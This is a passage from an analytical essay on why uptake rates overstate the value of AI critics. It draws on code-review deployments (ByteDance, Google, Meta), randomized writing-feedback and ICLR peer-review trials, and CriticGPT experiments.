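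Ease of repair seems to matter, as it did at Amazon. Developers accepted 75.5% of the agents' comments that came with a ready-made edit and 64.6% of those without one. But a statistical model that combined this feature with length, clarity, relevance and type of explanation predicted acceptance only slightly better than guessing (it scored 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing). Most of what determines uptake therefore lies outside the comment's text.

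Importance has some influence on uptake, then, but so do accuracy, effort and local habit, and the overall rate mixes them together.

### Removing the comments people ignore

ByteDance uses the outdated rate to decide which rules to keep. It aims for an outdated rate of around 25% and a precision of around 65%, measured over 14 days. If a rule's comments are usually correct but developers rarely change the flagged code, it considers dropping the rule. Sun, Xu and colleagues give the example of a comment that flagged an unexplained "100" in the code, which was correct under the language's coding standards but which the developer disliked.

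The Go outdated rate stayed at about 15% for the first ten weeks, even as precision improved, and rose to about 20% after the company expanded the rules. The team began removing underperforming rules in week 14, and the rate then rose to its peak of 26.7%.

Part of such a climb is pure arithmetic. Across all 41 categories, the weighted average outdated rate is about 23.5%. If ByteDance dropped every category below 20%, the average for the remaining comments would be 27.7%, without any developer behaving differently. The discarded categories would include magic numbers and formatting, which few people would miss, but also SQL injection, resource leaks, concurrency faults and algorithm errors. (ByteDance removes single rules rather than whole categories, and it looks at precision too, so this is an illustration of the mechanism and not of what the company did.)

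Developers at Google can give AutoCommenter's comments a thumbs up or down, and the share of positive responses had stalled at 54%. Fifteen raters then examined about 370 comments, and the team identified 17 pieces of guidance that produced comments nobody could usefully act on. When the team excluded those pieces of guidance and recalculated the positive share from feedback developers had already given, it rose to 66%, entirely because fewer comments were counted.

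Removing correct comments that developers don't want may still increase the quality gain as well as the uptake rate. Sun, Xu and colleagues found that developers who face too many comments stop reading them, so an unwanted comment can keep developers from reading a better one.

The uptake rate rises whether or not this happens. Over many rounds, pruning by uptake selects for a critic whose comments people act on. A rule about SQL injection with an uptake of 11.5% is worth more per comment than a spelling rule with 31.5% if preventing one injection is worth more than about three corrected spellings. Pruning by uptake would still remove the SQL injection rule first. A company that wants to prune this way could protect itself by weighting each category by severity before comparing them, or by exempting the most serious categories.

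### Testing resolution against repair

None of the deployments establishes how often a "resolved" problem was actually repaired. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, tests this on constructed programs with known faults.

The paper's running example is a function called `parse_quantity`, which should reject any quantity that isn't positive. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3, and the code then goes through four revisions, r1 to r4. The table compares the fault's true status with the results of three methods for deciding whether it is gone. The first, a changed-line rule, marks the comment as resolved once the flagged lines change and never reopens it. The second reruns the reviewer's example, −3. The third tests −3 along with 0, which the function should reject, and 7, which it should accept.

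| Revision | What happens | Truth | Changed-line rule | One check | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | The function accepts −3 | Faulty | Open | Faulty | Faulty |
| r1 | The author reformats the code | Faulty | Resolved | Faulty | Faulty |
| r2 | A new condition rejects negative numbers but not zero | Faulty | Resolved | Fixed | Faulty |
| r3 | The author moves the test to a helper function and gets it right | Fixed | Resolved | Fixed | Fixed |
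| r4 | Somebody edits the helper, and zero gets through again | Faulty | Resolved | Fixed | Faulty |

The changed-line rule is wrong at three of the four revisions after the comment. The single check is wrong at two, because −3 doesn't cover everything the reviewer meant. The change at r4 is especially easy to miss because it is in a function the comment didn't mention.

Alenezi's main measure is the false-resolution rate:

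false-resolution rate = assessments that mark a fault as fixed while it is still present / all assessments in which the fault is still present

An assessment is a verdict on one fault at one revision. The study built 12 kinds of fault into small Python programs, including missing input checks, security holes and badly handled errors. Thirteen scripts of developer actions then generated revision histories like the one above, with unrelated edits inserted at random. This produced 441 review concerns and 1,284 assessments. The study ran six or seven hidden checks on every revision to determine whether the fault remained. It was present in 631 assessments, fixed in 561, and impossible to determine in 92, where the author had renamed the function.

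The changed-line rule marked 460 of the 631 still-present faults as resolved, a false-resolution rate of 73%. It was wrong after every cosmetic edit and after 82% of partial repairs. It also failed to mark 41 repaired states as resolved because the author had fixed the fault by adding lines around the flagged one. Of the faults it marked as resolved, 53% had been fixed.

These histories are constructed, and the 73% depends heavily on the mix of scripts, so it doesn't estimate the error rate at GitHub, ByteDance or anywhere else. The rule makes no mistakes on faults that nobody touches, and these made up only 137 of the 631. In a real log, where most comments lead to no edit, untouched faults would make up most of the denominator and the false-resolution rate would be much lower. The 53% is more relevant to interpreting an outdated rate, but it depends on how often real developers make cosmetic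 edits, partial repairs and later mistakes. Google's hand check found 80% for a similar quantity, using a better automatic sign.

The same kind of error does carry over. The rule can't distinguish a repair from a reformatting or detect a fault that returns.

Running checks on the code reduces both errors. When the only check was the reviewer's example, rerun whenever relevant code changed, the false-resolution rate was 0.37. It fell to 0.11 with three checks and 0.03 with five. The errors that remained with one check are partly due to the study's design, because Alenezi wrote the partial repairs to pass the reviewer's example.

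Rerunning the checks matters too. A version that used three checks but stopped after the first success had a rate of 0.30 and caught none of the faults that came back, while the version that kept checking caught 80%.

In those tests the extra checks came from the same pool as the hidden ones, which gave them an advantage. Alenezi therefore had an AI agent write three checks for each kind of fault after seeing only the comment and the original code, and had another agent write a separate set to serve as the truth. The false-resolution rate was 0.13, with a wide margin of error (0 to 0.26). The two sets of hidden checks disagreed about 92 of the 1,284 assessments, mostly because the comments were ambiguous, so some disagreement about whether an author has "resolved" a comment comes from disagreement about what the comment asked for. For instance, a comment might not make clear whether a function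 was allowed to alter a list that another part of the program had passed to it.

### Scoring a critic by running the revised code

We can use the same idea to score critics before deploying them. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) introduces c-CRAB, which turns comments by human reviewers into executable tests. An AI reviewer comments on the original code, a coding agent revises the code using those comments, and the benchmark runs the test on the result. The critic gets credit if the revised code passes, even if its comments are worded nothing like the human reviewer's.

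Testing the revised code is stricter than asking a language model whether two reviews raise the same concern. In one example, the human reviewer wanted a different type of text field, while the AI reviewer suggested increasing the maximum length of the existing one. A model judge treated the two reviews as equivalent, but the revised code failed the test, which checks for the field type the human requested.

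It is debatable whether the AI reviewer should have failed. If the longer limit would have solved the user's problem, the test penalized a reasonable alternative. Tests derived from human comments also don't count real faults that the human reviewers missed, which matters more as AI reviewers get better at finding them.

SWE-Review, another 2026 benchmark, measures an outcome further removed from the individual comment. According to Alenezi, it scores AI reviewers by how many software issues are resolved after rounds of writing, reviewing and revising code.

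Both benchmarks replace the human reviser with a model. They could therefore measure quality gain as Kim and colleagues did for writing, by having the agent revise once with the review and once without it. If the agent revises only with the review, a pass doesn't show that it needed the review.

Executable tests suit only some comments. A test can show that a function accepts zero when it shouldn't, but there is no obvious test for whether a constant needs explaining or a function is too long. Unexplained constants, or "magic numbers", alone account for a fifth of ByteDance's comments.

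### Comparisons within one system

Logs are most useful when the measure of uptake, the denominator and the developers stay the same. A company can then see whether uptake is rising, which categories of comment developers ignore, and whether a new model does better than the old one. The choice of denominator can still change the results of these comparisons.

Meta has a system that writes code edits in response to human reviewers' comments, so it helps with revision rather than critique. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports its uptake with two denominators. Code authors applied an edit for 19.75% of the comments that called for one, and applied 28.74% of the edits that the system showed them. The system doesn't show edits that fail automatic checks.

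When Meta replaced an earlier model with this one, the share of these comments that led to an accepted edit rose from 16.13% to 19.75%, a clear improvement. The share of shown edits that were accepted rose from 27.55% to 28.74%, which was not statistically significant. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that the system showed an edit for about 59% of these comments before the change and 69% after it. The new model helped mainly by producing more edits fit to show, since code authors were about as likely as before to accept each one.

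Meta's randomized trials also found a slowdown in review that the uptake rate didn't reflect. In the first trial, both authors and reviewers saw the suggested edits, and reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at each change because they felt responsible for checking the AI's work. Meta then collapsed the suggestions for reviewers, and a second trial found no significant slowdown. Authors applied edits for 10.7% of the relevant comments in the first trial and 10.5% in the second, so the two designs would have looked equally good judged by uptake rate alone.

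Beko's logs show a possible drawback of a similar sort. The average time to close a proposed change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after Beko began using the AI reviewer, although it fell by about half in one of the three projects. Authors may have spent the extra time making worthwhile repairs, or dealing with comments that didn't matter. There was no comparison group, so other changes at the company could also be responsible. Fourteen of the 22 developers surveyed thought code quality had improved slightly, but nobody measured it.

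The biggest gap in all these logs is that they don't record what authors would have fixed anyway. That is probably a lot in code review, where a human reviewer usually looks at the same code. AutoCommenter's guidance covers 68% of the human comments that cited a best practice in Google's past reviews, so a human might well have raised some of the same points.

In July 2023, Google randomly gave AutoCommenter to about half of its developers. Vijayvergiya and colleagues report a slight increase in coding speed, but no significant change in the length of reviews, the time developers spent on them, or the number of rounds. They don't report how many style problems remained in each group's merged code. Google could have run the tool silently on the control group's code and counted how many of the unseen comments no longer applied by the time of merging. If developers in the control group had fixed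 15% of the issues without being told about them, for example, the tool would account for only 25 percentage points of the 40% resolution rate.

That comparison would show how many extra fixes were made, but someone would still have to judge whether they improved the code. It would also miss any effect on the human reviewers, who may look less carefully once a tool has commented. One Beko developer worried that reviewers would assume the bot had already caught everything. Testing this requires watching people review code with and without a model's critique, as in a controlled experiment with 29 developers.

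## Randomised experiments with a no-feedback group

A no-feedback control supplies the number that code-review logs lack, namely how much authors would have revised without the comments.

The size of the correction varies widely. In one of the trials below, about a third of the revisions that followed a critique would have happened anyway, compared with about nine in ten in another.

### Why drafts improve by themselves

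People find faults when they reread their own work. In *Teacher response to student writing*, Fathman and Whalley (1990) compared four groups of English learners who revised their compositions. One group received teacher comments on grammar, one on content, one on both, and one received no comments. According to the summary in *Examining the Effect of Feedback in Beginning L2 Composition* (Gascoigne, 2004), all four groups significantly improved their content, including the group that received no comments, but grammar improved significantly only with comments on grammar.

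How much an uptake rate exaggerates a critic's contribution therefore depends on what the revisers can repair alone. In Gascoigne's own study, 25 beginners in French received 334 comments on grammar and mechanics, and 88% of these led to a correct repair. The study had no control group, but if these students resembled Fathman and Whalley's, most of the repairs probably needed the comments. I am less confident that the students needed the 64 requests for things like more detail. They generally responded well to those too, but students often add detail unasked when they rewrite a composition.

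Scores can also improve without any change to the drafts. Marks depend partly on luck, and a draft with a very low mark is more likely to have had bad luck than good. A second marking therefore tends to raise the lowest marks and lower the highest. This effect, called regression to the mean, may partly explain why 12 of the 28 eRevise pupils who began with the top score lost it.

Finally, people who choose to revise differ from people who don't. They may be more motivated, or have a teacher who is helping them.

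All three problems affect the data in *Democratizing Writing Support with AI*, in which Bühler, Bueno and Kasneci analyzed a year of voluntary use of a free German website. Learners submit a text there, get feedback from a language model, and can submit a new version. They resubmitted only about 15% of their texts. Another model scored the drafts, and the average overall score rose by 0.067 points on a five-point scale between the first and last versions. Scores rose for 19% of resubmitted texts, fell for 13%, and stayed the same for the rest.

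The weakest first drafts gained most, as regression to the mean would predict even if every writer benefited equally. Bühler and colleagues interpret the pattern as a greater benefit to weaker writers. In an earlier validation, the scoring model's consistency with itself was 0.80, which suggests that about a fifth of the variation in its scores is noise. On a second marking, scores should therefore move about a fifth of the way toward the average (roughly 3.67). The prediction in the table adds this movement to a gain of 0.067 points for every text.

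| First-draft score | Texts | Predicted change | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 225 | +0.40 | +0.39 |
| 3 | 819 | +0.20 | +0.21 |
| 4–5 | 1,643 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

This rough calculation assumes that the lowest group averaged 2 and the highest 4.25, and that the consistency figure also applies to these texts. Still, it reproduces the whole pattern without assuming that weak writers got anything extra from the feedback.

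Rereading or help from a teacher could explain the average gain of 0.067. Regression to the mean doesn't explain it, because chance rises and falls should roughly cancel across all the texts. Texts that learners revised four times gained 0.198 points, while those they revised once gained 0.049. Selection could explain this difference, since persistent learners may improve more anyway. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't support causal claims.

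How much of the text a learner changed had essentially no correlation (−0.02) with how much the score improved, so measuring uptake by the amount of editing would not have shown whether quality improved here.

### Comparing everyone as assigned

Random assignment deals with all three problems, because the control group also rereads its drafts, gets lucky and unlucky marks, and contains a similar share of motivated people. But the researcher has to compare everyone in the groups as assigned. If half the people in each group are diligent, and only the diligent ones in the feedback group read the critique, comparing those readers with the whole control group would mix the effect of diligence with the effect of the critique. An intention-to-treat comparison avoids this by including the people who never opened the feedback.

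In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 34,340 scientific preprints (papers posted online before formal publication) to two groups and emailed AI-written feedback to the authors in only one group. By the time the emails went out, authors had already posted new versions of 3,320 papers. The researchers excluded these from both groups, leaving 31,020 papers. This exclusion is legitimate because the feedback couldn't have influenced those revisions.

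Within a month, the feedback group had posted 0.005 more revisions per paper than the control group, a relative increase of 12.55%. This is one extra revision for every 200 papers, in addition to about eight that would have appeared without the feedback. Counting all revisions posted after the feedback would wrongly attribute all nine to it.

The effect on authors who read the feedback must be larger, since the estimate includes those who ignored the email. Wang and colleagues compared the types of edits and found somewhat more substantive changes in the feedback group, but they call this analysis exploratory. They did not score the quality of the revised papers.

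### The ICLR 2025 trial

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, ran a trial of AI feedback on its peer reviews in late 2024. Here the draft is a referee's review of a paper, the reviser is the referee, and the critic is an AI system that comments on vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answers, and unprofessional remarks in the review.

In the experiment reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), the organizers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups and selected none, half or all of each paper's reviews for feedback, depending on the group. About an hour after a referee submitted a selected review, the LLM system privately posted its suggestions. The referee could revise the review or ignore the suggestions.

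Of 44,831 reviews, the organizers selected 22,467 for feedback and left 22,364 as controls. The system posted feedback on 18,946 of the selected reviews. It judged another 2,692 good enough already, and its feedback on the remaining 829 failed automatic quality checks. (Thakkar and colleagues give the share without feedback as 7.9%, but that is a share of all reviews. It is 15.7% of the selected ones.)

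Referees updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of the control reviews. In the control group, only updates made at least an hour after submission counted, and tiny edits such as typo corrections didn't count in either group. If referees who received feedback would otherwise have updated at the control rate, about 35% of their updates would have happened without it.

That comparison isn't quite between random groups, because the recipients exclude reviews that the system judged good enough, while the controls include similar reviews. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (2025) describes the 18,946 recipients as randomly selected, but strictly speaking, only the full group of 22,467 was.

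The exclusion probably doesn't change the result much. If the referees who were selected but got no feedback never updated their reviews, the true baseline for recipients would be 11.2%, and 42% of their updates would have happened anyway. If those referees updated twice as often as the average control, that share would be 29%.

A proper intention-to-treat comparison requires the update rate for all 22,467 reviews selected for feedback. That rate would be 22.4% if none of the selected reviews that received no feedback changed, and 23.9% if they changed as often as the controls. Selection for feedback therefore raised the update rate by roughly 13 to 14.5 percentage points, less than the 17-point difference between recipients and controls.

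### Five uptake rates from one trial

Thakkar and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether the revised review incorporated each suggestion. Together, these judgements and the update counts give five different uptake rates for the same critic.

| What counts as uptake | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The referee updated the review | 18,946 reviews with feedback | 26.6% |
| The referee incorporated at least one suggestion | 18,946 reviews with feedback | 23.6% |
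| The referee incorporated at least one suggestion | 5,031 updated reviews | 89% |
| Average share of suggestions incorporated per review | 5,031 updated reviews | 69% |
| The referee incorporated the suggestion | 69,836 suggestions | 17.5% |

The last rate comes from dividing the 12,222 incorporated suggestions by all the suggestions posted. Thakkar and colleagues report it as 17.7%.

Quoting 89% would make the tool look successful and quoting 17.5% would make it look useless, though both figures are accurate. The 89% and 69% describe only referees who had already decided to revise, so they are weak evidence of how the tool would do with future referees.

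*What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* surveyed 51 people who had used the tool, and 56.9% said they had revised their reviews, more than twice the rate in the trial's records. The survey was voluntary, and people who had engaged with the feedback were probably more likely to answer.

The model's judgements of incorporation seem fairly reliable. They matched hand labels for 92% of 222 suggestions, and when the researchers rechecked the 15 disagreements, they sided with the model on 10. But a suggestion counts as incorporated whether the referee responds with their own knowledge or just copies the feedback. One referee had objected to an assumption behind a paper's theorems, and the system asked why it was a problem. The referee added a discussion of two earlier papers that had managed without the assumption and asked the authors for specific additions. Another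 referee had complained that a paper covered too few visual tasks. The system supplied two questions to ask the authors, and the referee pasted them in word for word, which also counted as incorporation.

### Did the reviews get better?

The trial's strongest evidence about the reviews themselves concerns their length. In an intention-to-treat comparison, reviews selected for feedback grew by an average of 21 words and control reviews by 7, so selection added 14 words.

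In the feedback group, reviews that referees updated grew by 80 words, while those they left alone grew by 2. This mostly compares referees who revised with referees who didn't. Control referees who updated their reviews seem to have added a similar amount. Only 9.4% of control referees updated, yet the control average rose by 7 words. If the other control reviews grew by zero to two words, the updated ones must have grown by about 54 to 74. The feedback therefore seems to have worked mainly by getting more referees to revise, with a smaller effect on how much each one wrote.

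To assess quality, Thakkar and colleagues asked two AI researchers to compare original and revised reviews without knowing which was which. The researchers preferred the revised version in 89% of 100 cases. This is good evidence that referees who follow most of the suggestions usually improve their reviews, but it isn't an estimate of the quality gain.

The sample included only updated reviews that had received three or four suggestions and incorporated more than 60% of them, so the result can't show how quality varies with uptake. The raters also compared each review with its own first draft. They might have preferred the revised version just as often for control referees who updated their reviews without any feedback.

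Length may also have influenced the raters. Updated reviews were on average 80 words longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research in which people judging peer reviews were strongly biased by length.

The organizers could fill much of this gap without running another trial. They could have raters compare the first and final versions of a random sample of updated reviews from both groups, and count every review that nobody updated as unchanged. If raters preferred the update 89% of the time in each group and the original the other 11%, each 100 updates would produce a net 78 improvements. With 13 to 14.5 more updates per 100 selected reviews, the feedback would produce a net 10 or 11 extra improved reviews. This estimate would change if the control group's updates were better or worse than the feedback group's.

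The randomisation supports some claims about what happened afterwards. When a review had been selected for feedback, authors' rebuttals were 6% longer and referees' replies were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement and satisfaction, but they didn't measure satisfaction, and a longer rebuttal could also mean that the referee had asked for more work. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant.

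These figures come from the April 2025 preprint. A journal version followed in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

### Placebo critiques

The control groups in the ICLR and preprint experiments received no message, so some of the extra revisions may have come from a reminder that the draft could still be improved. A placebo critique, which looks like feedback but has no useful content for the recipient, can separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of the advice.

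Wang and colleagues considered sending a message without content but decided against it because authors might dismiss it as spam. They argue that the feedback probably did more than remind authors to revise, because the feedback group made more substantive edits. That evidence is suggestive at best. A short email with a generic revision checklist would have been a plausible placebo, although a good checklist might itself help.

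Srivastava, Goodman and Sadigh (2023), in *Generating Language Corrections for Teaching Physical Control Tasks*, tested CORGI, a model that compares a learner's movements with an expert's and writes a short correction, such as "make it all a bit bigger". Participants had three attempts to draw a character the way an expert had drawn it. They all received a numerical score but never saw the expert's movements. One group also received CORGI's corrections. Of the two control groups, one received corrections chosen at random from the same type of task, and the other received no corrections.

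| Group (20 people each) | Change in score from first to third attempt |
|---|---|
| CORGI's corrections | +1.84 ± 0.70 |
| Random corrections | −0.17 ± 1.16 |
| No corrections | −0.20 ± 1.01 |

The gain from CORGI was about 2 points over either control. Random corrections did no better than no feedback, which suggests that people benefited from the content of CORGI's corrections and not merely from receiving corrections.

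The study is too small to establish this. The main result reached only p < 0.1, weaker than the usual standard of 0.05. The ± values appear to be standard errors, judging by the reported effect size. If so, the difference between random corrections and none has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so random corrections could have helped or harmed people by more than CORGI's corrections seem to have helped.

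Placebo critiques can do harm because people may follow them. Kim and colleagues' shuffled critiques, for instance, did worse than no critique, so their critic's gain was 1.81 points over no critique but would be 2.23 if measured against the shuffled critiques. A trial with only a placebo group for comparison can therefore make a critic look more useful than it is, so the best design also includes a no-feedback group.

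CORGI also illustrates why developers seldom train critics directly on human improvement. Srivastava and colleagues define the best correction as the one that most reduces the gap between the learner's next attempt and the expert's. They had no accurate model of how a person would respond to a given correction, so they couldn't optimize for this and instead trained CORGI to imitate corrections written by people.

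### Trials that score the revised text

Some writing trials come closer to measuring quality gain because they score the revised texts of students with and without feedback. In a 2024 trial by Meyer and colleagues, 459 German tenth-graders wrote argumentative essays in English. One group revised with feedback from GPT-3.5. According to *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), the control group also revised, but with only a general instruction to do so. Feedback improved the revisions by 0.19 standard deviations.

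That is a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student with feedback would score higher than a randomly chosen student without it about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The 89% preference in the ICLR trial comes from comparing selected reviews with their own first drafts. Only the 55% reflects what feedback added to a revision that students were making anyway.

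Bühler and colleagues also describe a larger trial from 2025, in which Lo, Wong and Chan studied 1,102 university students in Hong Kong. Students who received feedback from ChatGPT improved their essays significantly more than those who received none, though the effect was again modest (r = 0.21). So feedback from even these models, which are now several generations old, can produce a quality gain.

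Many students can gain nothing even when the average gain is this size. In another study that Bühler and colleagues cite, 937 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 received automated feedback and instructions to revise. Twenty percent made no revisions, and 47% revised without improving their performance. If any revision counts as uptake, the uptake rate was 80%, but only a third of the pupils improved.

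Many trials compare two kinds of feedback without a no-feedback group. This is often the only ethical option in a real course, and it is enough to show which kind works better. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports such a trial with 354 economics students. Teaching assistants wrote feedback by hand for some students, and for the others they could adopt, edit or dismiss AI suggestions. Students in the AI-assisted group produced significantly better revisions.

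Their gains were also larger when the assistants had adopted more of the AI's suggestions. Nobody randomised how many suggestions an assistant adopted, so this doesn't show that higher uptake caused better essays. More conscientious assistants may have adopted more suggestions, or the AI may have had more to offer on drafts that were easy to improve.

Comparisons of this type can still separate actual usefulness from perceived usefulness. Bühler and colleagues also summarize a trial with 269 trainee teachers, in which one group received feedback that GPT-4 had adapted to their answers and the other received fixed text written by an expert. Compared with the fixed text, the adapted feedback raised perceived usefulness by 0.51 standard deviations and the quality of the trainees' justifications by 0.31, but it had no significant effect on the accuracy of their decisions.

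The same approach can isolate the effect of one component of a critique. In *Automated writing evaluation* (McCarthy, Roscoe and colleagues, 2022), 119 high-school students each wrote and revised six essays. All received automated advice on writing strategy before revising, and a random half could also use spelling and grammar checkers. Trained raters scored the 1,428 drafts.

The students used the checkers on most of their drafts, but access to them had no significant effect on overall essay quality. It did help students revise some specific aspects of their essays. Mechanics scores rose by 0.26 points between drafts with the checkers and by 0.02 without them, and scores for word choice, voice and conclusions also rose more with the checkers.

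The first draft of the first essay provides a small no-feedback comparison, because no student had yet received strategy advice. Half the students had the checkers and half had no help, and their scores did not differ significantly on any scale. The easy corrections that checkers offer may therefore raise uptake much more than quality.

Overall scores rose between drafts in both groups. McCarthy and colleagues credit the strategy advice together with the chance to revise, but every student got both, so the study can't separate their effects. The advice may have helped, but the students also had ten more minutes to work on their essays, and extra time alone seemed to help ArgRewrite's control group a good deal.

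## Experiments with reviewers who start from a model's critique

In the experiments below, a model critiques some code, a summary or a translation, and a reviewer edits the critique into a final version by deleting some points and adding others. Uptake is the share of the model's points that the reviewer keeps. Quality is the share of known faults that the final critique identifies. Reviewers in the control group write their critiques from scratch.

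The three main experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used GPT-4 or weaker models. Their results are outdated as a measure of what critics can find, but they are still useful evidence of what reviewers did with the critiques.

### Twenty-nine developers and 48 planted faults

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in 12 small programs. Some made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. Others made it incorrect, such as a hexadecimal converter that used base 8 instead of 16. Twenty-nine developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions.

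In the manual condition, developers started without a review. In the second condition, they started with a review by GPT-4. In the third, they started with a complete review, in which the researchers had named every planted fault. GPT-4 reworded this review, and the researchers told developers that it was automatically generated.

| Average per review | Manual | GPT-4 review supplied | Complete review supplied |
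|---|---|---|---|
| Points supplied | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied points kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Points the developer added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted faults found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Total time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

The third row is the total number of points in the final review minus the number kept.

Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points on average. The figures in the table give 81% (7.1 of 8.8), but both percentages can be right if developers kept a larger share of the points in short reviews than in long ones.

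Despite this high uptake, developers who started from GPT-4's reviews found no more of the planted faults than developers who had no help. GPT-4's reviews named 42% of the faults on average, and the developers who started from them found only slightly more. They did report more low-severity issues, and their reviews were much longer (28 sentences against 16), which gives the code's author more to read. The differences in time taken and in the developers' confidence in their reviews were not statistically significant.

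### Overlap or a narrower search

Suppose developers kept every planted fault that GPT-4 named. Those faults account for 42 of the 50 percentage points, so the developers found only another 8 points themselves, or about 14% of the faults that GPT-4 had missed. If they had found half of the missed faults, as developers without help did for planted faults overall, they would have reached 71%. (This is rough, since the 42% is a mean and the 50% a median.)

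Tufano and colleagues conclude that the supplied review narrowed where developers looked for problems. Developers who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for the manual group. Each review covered about as many lines as a manual one, but developers who examined the same program tended to comment on the same places. This overlap would especially hurt a team that assigns two reviewers hoping they will notice different things.

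But the same result could arise without any narrowing if GPT-4 found the easy faults and missed the ones that people also miss. Developers would then have found most of GPT-4's 42% anyway, so the review would have added little.

The drop in developers' own points from 7.7 to 4.7 doesn't settle the question either, because nobody needs to write a comment that is already there. In the complete-review condition, developers wrote 2.1 fewer points of their own. They would probably have found about two of the four supplied faults without help, so overlap alone can explain the 2.1-point drop.

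The study's data are public, so somebody could check how often the manual group found the faults that GPT-4 missed. A rate near 14% would mean the supplied review did no harm, while a rate near 50% would mean it stopped developers from finding faults they would otherwise have caught.

The null result is also imprecise. Under the study's statistical model, if developers find 50% of the faults alone, the rate with GPT-4's review could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 66%, a range that includes both a useful gain and a serious loss.

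### When the supplied review is complete

Developers kept nearly all the points in the complete review, and the share of planted faults found rose from 50% to about 100%. Uptake was similar for the other supplied review, but that review produced no gain. Keeping a critic's points therefore raises quality when they are the right points.

GPT-4's main problem was that it missed more than half of the planted faults, although developers accepted most of its comments as valid. A critic therefore needs to make true comments and include the important faults. Uptake gives some information about whether the comments are true, but almost none about whether they include the important faults.

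The gain in this condition is close to automatic, since anyone who kept the supplied comments unchanged would score 100%. The condition also doesn't test whether developers would have caught a false comment, because the researchers supplied none. The developers seem to have done some checking, as they spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 in the manual condition.

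### Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, OpenAI's contractors reviewed ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. Some started from a blank form, and others from one pre-filled with comments from CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to point out bugs. Those with a pre-filled form often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, and less often reworded comments or added new ones. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

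The ratings for this comparison used natural bugs, which an earlier rater had noticed in ChatGPT's code. Contractors with CriticGPT's help wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone, meaning they missed fewer clear and severe problems. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Contractors alone reported the fewest invented bugs and trivial complaints, CriticGPT alone reported the most, and assisted contractors fell in between.

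High uptake would have been a bad sign here, because a contractor who kept everything would have submitted CriticGPT's critique unchanged, including every invented bug. Deletions were a large part of what people contributed, and each one lowers the uptake rate whether or not it was right.

That contribution appears only when comprehensiveness and invented bugs are considered together, not in overall preferences. Raters preferred the assisted critiques to the unaided ones 60% of the time, and CriticGPT's own critiques to the unaided ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT can be set to make fewer claims, so that it invents fewer bugs but also misses more real ones. The assisted contractors achieved a better combination of comprehensiveness and few invented bugs than CriticGPT did at any of the settings tested.

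A more complete critique may still not lead to a better decision. In another experiment in the same paper, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. They couldn't run the code, but they could read critiques of both solutions from an early critic. The critiques didn't help significantly, apparently because the critic couldn't spot the bugs either.

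OpenAI also tried a simpler version of CriticGPT, which didn't search through several possible critiques for the best one, on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated such answers similarly poorly 6% of the time. The 6% comes from a separate sample that wasn't limited to answers in which the critic reported a problem. Some of the difference could therefore come from the critic picking out worse answers, which would be useful in itself.

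### Labelers who looked for flaws in summaries

The gain on planted faults was clearer in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, where unaided labelers found 27% of the faults and assisted labelers found 45%. Assisted labelers could adopt any of the model's critiques with a click and then edit the text, but they edited only 15% of those they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as unaided labelers wrote. Their total, including critiques they wrote themselves, was only about half again as large, so they must have written about half as many of their own as unaided labelers did. As with Tufano's developers, some of that drop is overlap between the model's critiques and those the labelers would have written themselves.

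Adopting so many critiques almost unedited could have introduced many false complaints. The people who had planted the flaws checked for this by judging whether each critique was valid. They accepted 71% of critiques from assisted labelers and 73% from unaided ones. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary with assistance, but the acceptance rates imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. Whether assistance helps overall depends on how much harm an invalid critique does.

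Assisted labelers were also harsher. They found something to criticize in 78% of model-written summaries and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, while unaided labelers found something to criticize in 54% and gave an average of 5.6. These summaries had no planted flaws, so nobody knows which ratings were more accurate.

The labelers may have gained more than Tufano's developers because they had more room to improve. Unaided labelers found only about a quarter of the planted flaws. The passages were long, and the labelers were told to read only as much as they needed, so a critique could direct them to parts they would otherwise have skipped.

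### Newer experiments on translation and fact-checking

Experiments with translators give mixed evidence on whether a supplied critique narrows a reviewer's search for errors. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, gave professional translators text in which GPT-4 had already marked errors. They also planted nonsense phrases and left them unmarked. Translators marked 71% of these phrases when they had GPT-4's marks and 56% when they started from scratch, whereas a narrower search would have led them to mark fewer with GPT-4's marks.

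However, the result reversed when the translators scored each passage. Those who started from scratch scored the damaged version below the original 86% of the time, compared with 76% for those given GPT-4's marks. The assistance may have made people more willing to mark errors but no better at noticing them.

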